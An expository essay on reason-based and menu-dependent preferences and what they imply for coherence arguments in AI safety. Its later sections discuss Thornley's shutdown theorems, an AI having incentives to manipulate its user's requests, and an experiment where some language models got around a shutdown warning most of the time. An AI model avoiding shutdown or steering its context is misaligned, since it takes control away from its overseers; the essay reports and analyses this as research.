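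Suppose we have seen someone choose only from {A, B} and {A, B, C} in the job example. They now face {A, B, D}, where D is a new job that A dominates and B doesn't. If they care about how many jobs each option dominates, the boldest method predicts that they will choose A, which again dominates one job. Under the context-variant explanation, the method predicts a three-way tie, because we have no evidence that D's presence makes any new property matter and the method therefore treats the menu like {A, B}. An observer could test the two explanations by offering D.

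Bold predictions can easily be wrong. Someone who had watched William choose only from baskets without chocolate might attribute Pauline's reasons structure to him and wrongly predict that he stays polite when a basket includes a chocolate-covered pear. Dietrich and List prove that the boldest method is accurate if the observed reasons structure can be extended to explain all the agent's choices without adding new context properties that affect what matters to the agent. We can't check this assumption using past choices alone, although observing a wide variety of contexts makes it safer.

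### Which choices the model rules out

Whether a choice function has a reason-based explanation depends on which properties the modeller may use. Dietrich and List prove that, for any given set of properties, an explanation exists if and only if the choices satisfy two conditions.

One condition is that if two options in a context share every property on the list, the agent must choose both or neither. Someone who always takes the red one of two small apples violates this condition if colour isn't on the list.

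The other condition applies Richter's condition to bundles instead of options. A bundle here includes all of an option's properties on the list, whether or not they matter to the agent. An agent *reveals* that bundle S is at least as good as bundle T by choosing an option with S when an option with T is available. If the agent has revealed that S is at least as good as every bundle available in some context, they must choose an option with S in that context.

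Suppose someone always takes the apple, choosing a small apple over a big banana and a big apple over a small banana. Neither basket contains chocolate, and every fruit is the last of its kind, so the only bundles are {small} and {big}. The second choice reveals that {big} is at least as good as {small}, which means this person should also have been willing to take the big banana from the first basket. They were not, so no reasons structure that uses only the five fruit properties can explain their choices.

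Liking apples is not irrational, and if we add "is an apple" to the list, the choice is easy to explain. So a violation may mean that the agent is inconsistent, or just that the modeller has left out something the agent cares about.

The conditions also rule out some cycles. With three fruits of different kinds and sizes, and no chocolate, an agent might choose the big fruit over the medium one, the medium over the small, and the small over the big. These three choices are allowed on their own because the ranking of bundles need not be transitive. But the agent must also choose a fruit when all three are available and, as with the three cars, they will have rejected that fruit in one of the pairs, which breaks the condition on bundles.

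However, the conditions don't constrain how choices from a basket that contains chocolate relate to choices from one that doesn't, because "chocolate-offering" is part of every bundle in the first basket and of none in the second. The model would therefore allow someone to take the largest fruit normally but the smallest whenever chocolate is present. Each context property on the list can divide the contexts into more groups, and the agent's choices need to be consistent only within each group.

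In the extreme case, the list of properties includes a separate one for every option in every context, such as "this is the medium slice, chosen from this particular menu". Each bundle of properties then appears in only one context, so no two choices can conflict and every choice function has an explanation. But the explanation is only that the agent preferred this option in this context, which Dietrich and List find as unhelpful as "because I preferred it".

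Dietrich and List reply that the standard theory can also be made to fit any choices. If we describe every option as "x, chosen from menu K", each option appears on only one menu, and any pattern of choices fits some preference relation. The standard theory is therefore falsifiable only if we first assume how finely to describe the options. They compare this with the nineteenth-century astronomers who tried to save Newton's theory by supposing that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit.

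This is a fair reply, but the two theories are still not equally restrictive in practice. A standard theorist who takes the slices of cake as the options has to defend only that description, while Dietrich and List, starting with the same slices, must also defend a list of properties. They compare choosing the list to choosing the explanatory variables in a statistical study, and that choice should be subject to the same discipline. A specific reasons structure is easier to test. If Pauline takes the last banana when there are two apples in the basket, we know that we have described her wrongly.

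### Why not redescribe the options?

If agents perceive options as bundles of properties, we could simply define the options as those bundles and keep the standard theory. Pauline has an ordinary, fixed ranking of six bundles, after all. Dietrich and List give three reasons for keeping options and bundles separate:

- The modeller doesn't know in advance which properties the agent will notice, and can at best infer them from the agent's choices.
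- The agent may perceive the same option through different properties in different contexts.
- An option's relational properties can change with the context. The same slice of cake may be the largest on one plate and the second largest on another, and if we call it two different slices, we lose the sense in which it is the same one.

These are good reasons to keep track of both descriptions, but they don't show that Pauline's preferences conflict with the standard theory once we redescribe her options. Dietrich and List acknowledge that we can interpret their model either as context-dependent preferences over fixed options or as fixed preferences over options that the agent perceives differently in each context. The advantage of their approach is that the modeller has to say which properties justify the redescription.

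The philosopher John Broome proposed a stricter test in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) explains it using Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice defends these cyclic preferences by distinguishing two ways of staying at home, because staying would look cowardly only if he could have gone mountaineering. From best to worst, his ranking is then staying at home instead of visiting Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering, which contains no cycle.

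If people can always draw such distinctions, transitivity no longer rules anything out. Broome therefore proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the fear of looking cowardly doesn't make it rational to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, the two are the same outcome and Maurice's preferences are irrational. Alternatively, Broome proposed keeping the outcomes separate but requiring Maurice to be indifferent between them, which also rules out his ranking. The polite guest would presumably pass the test, because it is reasonable to care whether one is taking the largest slice.

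The drawback of this solution is that rationality now restricts what people may care about. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome describes a moderate Humean as someone who thinks no single preference is irrational, but some combinations are. As Mamou explains, Broome argues this position is unstable. A moderate Humean can't require Maurice to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, and without some such requirement, transitivity places no limits on his choices.

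The philosopher James Dreier looked for a weaker test. He would ask whether Maurice really cares about what he is turning down, and in particular whether he would prefer "staying at home when Rome was the alternative" to mountaineering. Mamou objects that someone else could have the same cycle for a different reason. Mauricette loves skiing and prefers mountaineering to staying at home, whichever trip she would be turning down, but she feels homesick in Rome if she knows that she could have stayed at home. She fails Dreier's test, although her preferences are as understandable as Maurice's.

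The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) distinguishes empirical limits on redescription from normative ones, and notes that Dietrich and List's framework lets us state explicitly which properties count as legitimate reasons. Dietrich and List's own criterion for explaining choices is empirical. They include a property if it could plausibly make a difference to the agent. If a shopper avoided yoghurts with an even number of letters on the label, they could explain the choices by including that property. Broome, whose criterion is normative, would presumably refuse to count it as a difference between outcomes, because it gives nobody a reason to prefer one yoghurt to another.

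## What menu-dependent preferences do to coherence arguments

Some AI safety researchers argue that advanced AI systems will behave as expected utility maximisers whatever their goals are, because any other way of choosing would lose them things they want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, associate this coherence argument with Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. It runs roughly as follows:

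- An agent whose preferences break certain axioms can be led into a loss it could have avoided.
- Advanced AI systems will not accept avoidable losses.
- They will therefore satisfy the axioms, and an agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

The argument matters for safety because, for a wide range of utility functions, a maximiser would have reason to gain power and avoid being shut down.

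John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version has four axioms. *Completeness* requires the agent to rank any two prospects, possibly as ties. *Transitivity* requires an agent who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C, and likewise for ties. *Continuity* requires that small enough changes in probability never reverse a strict preference. *Independence* requires a preference between two prospects to stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third.

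Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that agents who satisfy these axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. Their theorem doesn't show that agents who break the axioms will lose anything. The philosopher Elliott Thornley therefore objects that the theorems cited in coherence arguments assume the axioms they are said to support. Money pumps are supposed to show that agents who break the axioms will lose something, but they rely on further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

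Completeness is the main point of dispute. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Beetle and a Hybrid but doesn't regard them as equally good, and has the same attitude to a scratched Beetle and the Hybrid. The agent might swap the Beetle for the Hybrid, and then the Hybrid for the scratched Beetle, which is worse than the original car. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This reply weakens the whole argument for the axioms, because their most extensive defence, by Johan Gustafsson, uses completeness to argue for the other three.

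One reply is that the theorems still constrain agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. For example, the complete class theorem in statistics shows that, under certain technical conditions, such an agent can avoid dominated policies only by maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities. But we need separate grounds for thinking an AI system's preferences will be complete and transitive.

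The axioms are also stated for pairs of options, with no mention of what else is available. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, states the underlying assumption explicitly and calls it *Option Set Independence*. If the agent weakly prefers X to Y given one set of options, it must do so given every set. The polite guest's preferences violate this condition. Dietrich and List's two papers do not apply their theory to coherence arguments, but we can use their examples to see what happens when the condition fails.

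### Charging the car chooser

Suppose the car chooser from the 2013 paper owns the Beetle. When this agent compares two cars, it considers only the reasons that distinguish them, and its circular ranking of those reasons leads it to prefer the Hummer to the Beetle, the Hybrid to the Hummer, and the Beetle to the Hybrid. A dealer offers these three swaps in turn and charges £10 for each. If the agent cares enough about each difference to pay, it ends up with the Beetle again and is £30 poorer.

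An agent who knew about all three offers, and could end the trading by refusing one, would avoid this. It would buy the Hummer and stop, because the next swap would eventually lead back to the Beetle. But the dealer can also exploit an agent who looks ahead. Suppose the agent has no car, and the dealer offers the Hummer today for £10. If the agent waits, it can have the Beetle free tomorrow, and if it waits again, it can choose freely between the Hybrid and the Hummer on the third day.

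The agent predicts that it would take the Hybrid on the third day. It prefers the Beetle to the Hybrid, so it would take the Beetle on the second day. Today's choice is therefore between the Hummer for £10 and a free Beetle, and the agent pays for the Hummer. It could have had the Hummer for free by waiting until the third day.

This assumes that the agent compares the cars two at a time. If it treated all three as a single menu, they would tie, as in the 2013 example, and the agent would have no reason to pay. So whether the dealer can exploit the agent depends partly on whether the agent's menu is the cars in the current offer or all the cars it could eventually get.

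Additive weights block both pumps. When the agent adds up the weights of the reasons, those that two cars share cancel out:

total(x) − total(y) = weight of reasons true only of x − weight of reasons true only of y

Let f, b and g be the weights of being fast, big and green. The Hummer's total is f + b and the Beetle's is f + g, so the difference is b − g. When the agent ignores speed, it also compares b with g. Each choice between two cars therefore follows their totals, so the choices can't form a cycle.

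The gains from the three swaps are b − g, g − f and f − b, which add up to zero. They can't all be positive, so the agent won't pay for all three. If the weights are 3 for fast, 2 for big and 1 for green, the Hummer scores 5, the Beetle 4 and the Hybrid 3. The agent might pay to swap the Beetle for the Hummer, but would then refuse to swap the Hummer for the Hybrid.

This agent's motivating reasons still change with the menu, but it chooses as if they didn't. If it overlooks some of the reasons that distinguish the cars, the cycle can return, and the agent can again be money-pumped.

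### Charging the polite guest

The polite guest has a stable rule, but a host can still try to profit from it. The guest holds the small slice, and the medium one is also available. The host brings out a large slice, so the medium slice is no longer the largest, and the guest pays a penny to swap for it. The host then takes the large slice away. The guest now holds the largest slice on offer and pays another penny to swap back. The guest has the small slice again and has lost two pennies.

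This works if the guest thinks only about the slices currently on the table. Suppose instead that the guest knows the large slice will be gone before anyone eats. The guest then has three possible plans:

| Plan | Slice eaten | Largest on offer? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to swap | small | no | nothing |
| Swap and keep the medium slice | medium | yes | 1p |
| Swap and then swap back | small | no | 2p |

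A guest with a fixed ranking of slices paired with menus can compare these plans. The guest prefers the small slice to the medium one when the medium is the largest, and prefers keeping the pennies to losing them, so the guest refuses the first swap. If the guest could eat the medium slice while the large one was still there, paying a penny might be worthwhile, but then the penny would buy something the guest wanted.

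The polite guest therefore violates Option Set Independence without being vulnerable to this pump. The host can exploit only a guest who doesn't look ahead, and a guest can look ahead and still be polite.

### When looking ahead is not enough

Foresight protects the guest because the guest cares about the same things all evening. William, from the 2016 paper, is different because he stops caring about politeness when he smells chocolate.

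Suppose a basket contains two small apples and a big banana. William can pay a penny to choose now, or wait and choose for free after the host adds a chocolate-covered pear. He now prefers an apple, because taking the last banana would be impolite. But he knows that once he smells the chocolate, he will care only about size and take the banana. He therefore pays a penny for an apple now, although he could have waited and taken the same apple for free.

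Here William loses the penny because of his foresight. If he were short-sighted, he would have waited and taken the banana for free. He pays the penny to control his later choice, much as someone might take a detour to avoid a tempting bar.

William would avoid such costs if the same properties always mattered to him, but the money pump doesn't show which properties those should be. He would want to stay polite before he smells the chocolate and to take the biggest fruit afterwards, and sticking to either policy would save him the penny.

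Describing William as caring about the same properties in every context, as Dietrich and List's Proposition 3 allows, doesn't help either. That construction preserves his choices by ranking options within each context. It doesn't specify how he compares an apple taken before the chocolate arrives with a banana taken afterwards, and he needs that comparison to decide whether to pay.

### Does redescription save the argument?

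A defender of the coherence argument could say that all these agents maximise utility once we describe their options properly. If each option's description includes its menu, we can assign utility 1 to whatever the agent chooses from each menu and 0 to everything else. We could even describe the car chooser as wanting to own a Beetle after paying for three swaps.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses an objection to coherence arguments by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that relies on this flexibility. Any behaviour maximises *some* utility function. For example, a creature twitching on the ground maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else. So maximising expected utility doesn't imply that an AI system will pursue goals in any ordinary sense, let alone dangerous ones.

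The defender therefore has to limit redescription, either with a rule like Broome's or with evidence about what the agent cares about. Otherwise, we can infer almost nothing from the argument about how an AI system will behave.

Grace replies to Shah that an agent's behaviour can look coherent even when its preferences are incoherent. In Grace's example, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and gets no more than the original membership offered. If the assistant wants gym access and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this series of purchases.

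Grace concludes that coherence arguments make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. An incoherent agent or its developers may reform its preferences, or more coherent competitors may replace it. Grace expects these pressures usually to make agents more goal-directed, because the agents will waste less effort working against themselves.

This is a good reply to Shah, but it gives the polite guest little reason to change. Grace considers an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days, and accepts that it faces no obvious internal pressure to change, because its preferences don't conflict. The same is true of the guest. The car chooser and William have more reason to change, since they can lose money even when they look ahead. A reasons structure could help us distinguish these cases because it describes what the agent cares about, but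 we would need evidence beyond the agent's choices to identify the right structure.

Developers might still want to change an agent that has no internal conflict. If an assistant pays more for red balls on Tuesdays, but its owner values them the same every day, the owner has a reason to correct it. An owner would presumably also have a reason to correct a polite assistant that always bought the second-cheapest ticket.

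Grace doesn't claim to know how strong these pressures are and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have considerable downsides and only limited benefits. They also cite a result by Modibo Camara that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably compute choices that both maximise utility and satisfy the axioms, so an agent with such a function has to approximate. The host's pump illustrates Bales's point. To collect twopence, the host must know the guest's rule and control the cake, and guarding against every such host might take the guest more effort than twopence is worth.

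### Coherence within and across contexts

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not cite Dietrich and List's two papers, but they share the view that preferences come from reasons and that predicting preferences between new options requires knowing those reasons. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, people first evaluate the options by several standards, such as honesty or beauty, then try to combine the results into a ranking, and finally choose. They may be unable to combine the results when the values are too different to compare, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

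They apply this to AI by distinguishing *local* from *global* coherence. A tool can have consistent aims within each task without having preferences between tasks. We might try to build such a tool by making its reward depend on the context. But if it adds up its rewards over time, it will also have preferences about which contexts it is in. For example, an assistant that earns 1 point for each easy request and half a point for each hard one would have an incentive to persuade its user to make easier requests.

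The fixed ranking prevents the host from profiting by changing the menu against the polite guest's wishes, but it can give the guest the same incentive to change the menu. Suppose the guest most wants to eat the medium slice while a larger one is on the table. The guest might then pay the host to bring out a larger slice that nobody intends to eat.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving AI systems complete preferences among outcomes that involve the same sequence of contexts, but no preferences between outcomes that involve different sequences. A guest with these preferences could still refuse the host's swaps, because all three plans involve the same sequence of menus. But the guest would have no preference for having the large slice brought out. The proposal avoids the incentive to manipulate contexts, though they acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such systems at scale.

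Having no preferences between contexts may also make agents less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) criticises a related approach in which agents have preferences only between histories of the same length. Researchers trained agents to collect coins in a simple grid, where the agents could extend the game by pressing a button. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An agent trained in this way chooses between the two lengths at random, even if it could collect far more coins in the longer game. Likewise, an assistant with no preferences between contexts might not ask for information that would give it better options.

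### Shutdown and the menu

The first of the three theorems in Thornley's shutdown paper assumes menu-independence, through a condition called Option Set Independence. In the theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. These actions affect only the probability that the button is pressed. If the agent satisfies Option Set Independence and five other conditions, it will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it would rather keep running, and reliably try to cause shutdown if it would rather shut down.

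The theorem requires Option Set Independence because the agent chooses between actions with different probabilities of leading to running or shutting down, rather than directly between those outcomes. Without the condition, an agent might prefer running to shutting down when those are its only options, but not when it can also interfere with the button. We then couldn't use the theorem to predict what the agent will do.

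Thornley's second theorem concerns agents with complete and transitive preferences. For example, such an agent might prefer discovering more facts to fewer and be able to discover from zero to five in either a short life or a long one. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference between the two in at most six. In most cases, it will therefore have a reason to want the shutdown button pressed or left unpressed. The third theorem shows that patient agents will sometimes make sacrifices to influence the button. An agent might give up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering 101 later.

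All three theorems assume Option Set Independence, so an agent with menu-dependent preferences could avoid their conclusions. Thornley discusses Stuart Armstrong's proposal to adjust an agent's utility function so that it is always indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. Such an agent would violate Option Set Independence. Thornley thinks the proposal shows some promise, but notes that Nate Soares and colleagues found several ways these agents could still fail to be shutdownable.

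An agent modelled on the polite guest might refuse to interfere with the button because doing so would leave humans with less control than another available action. If we redescribe its options to include this fact, the agent can satisfy Option Set Independence, but it then breaks another of the first theorem's conditions, which requires indifference to attempts to manipulate the button. Thornley doubts that we could rely on training an aversion to such attempts into an agent, and redescribing the options does not solve that problem. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods of interference it met in training, or care too little about avoiding them when the stakes were high.

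Thorstad notes that Sen's work challenges menu-independence, but focuses on the difference between what an agent prefers in general and what it prefers once someone has asked it to stop, rather than pursuing Sen's challenge. In Thorstad's example, a dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. In Dietrich and List's terms, the request is a property of the context. The request could change what the agent cares about, or the agent could have cared about obeying requests all along.

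Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that shows how strongly such a request can affect AI systems. The researchers gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt also told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

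The experiment changed the instructions rather than the menu, so it is evidence of context-dependence in general but not of menu effects. We also can't tell from it whether the instruction changed what o3 and GPT-5 were responding to, or whether they were already disposed to follow instructions and hadn't received a clear one. The difference could matter if a model could influence its own instructions. A model that gives weight to shutdown requests only after receiving them might try to avoid receiving one, so it would be worth testing whether models that comply with these requests also let people make them.
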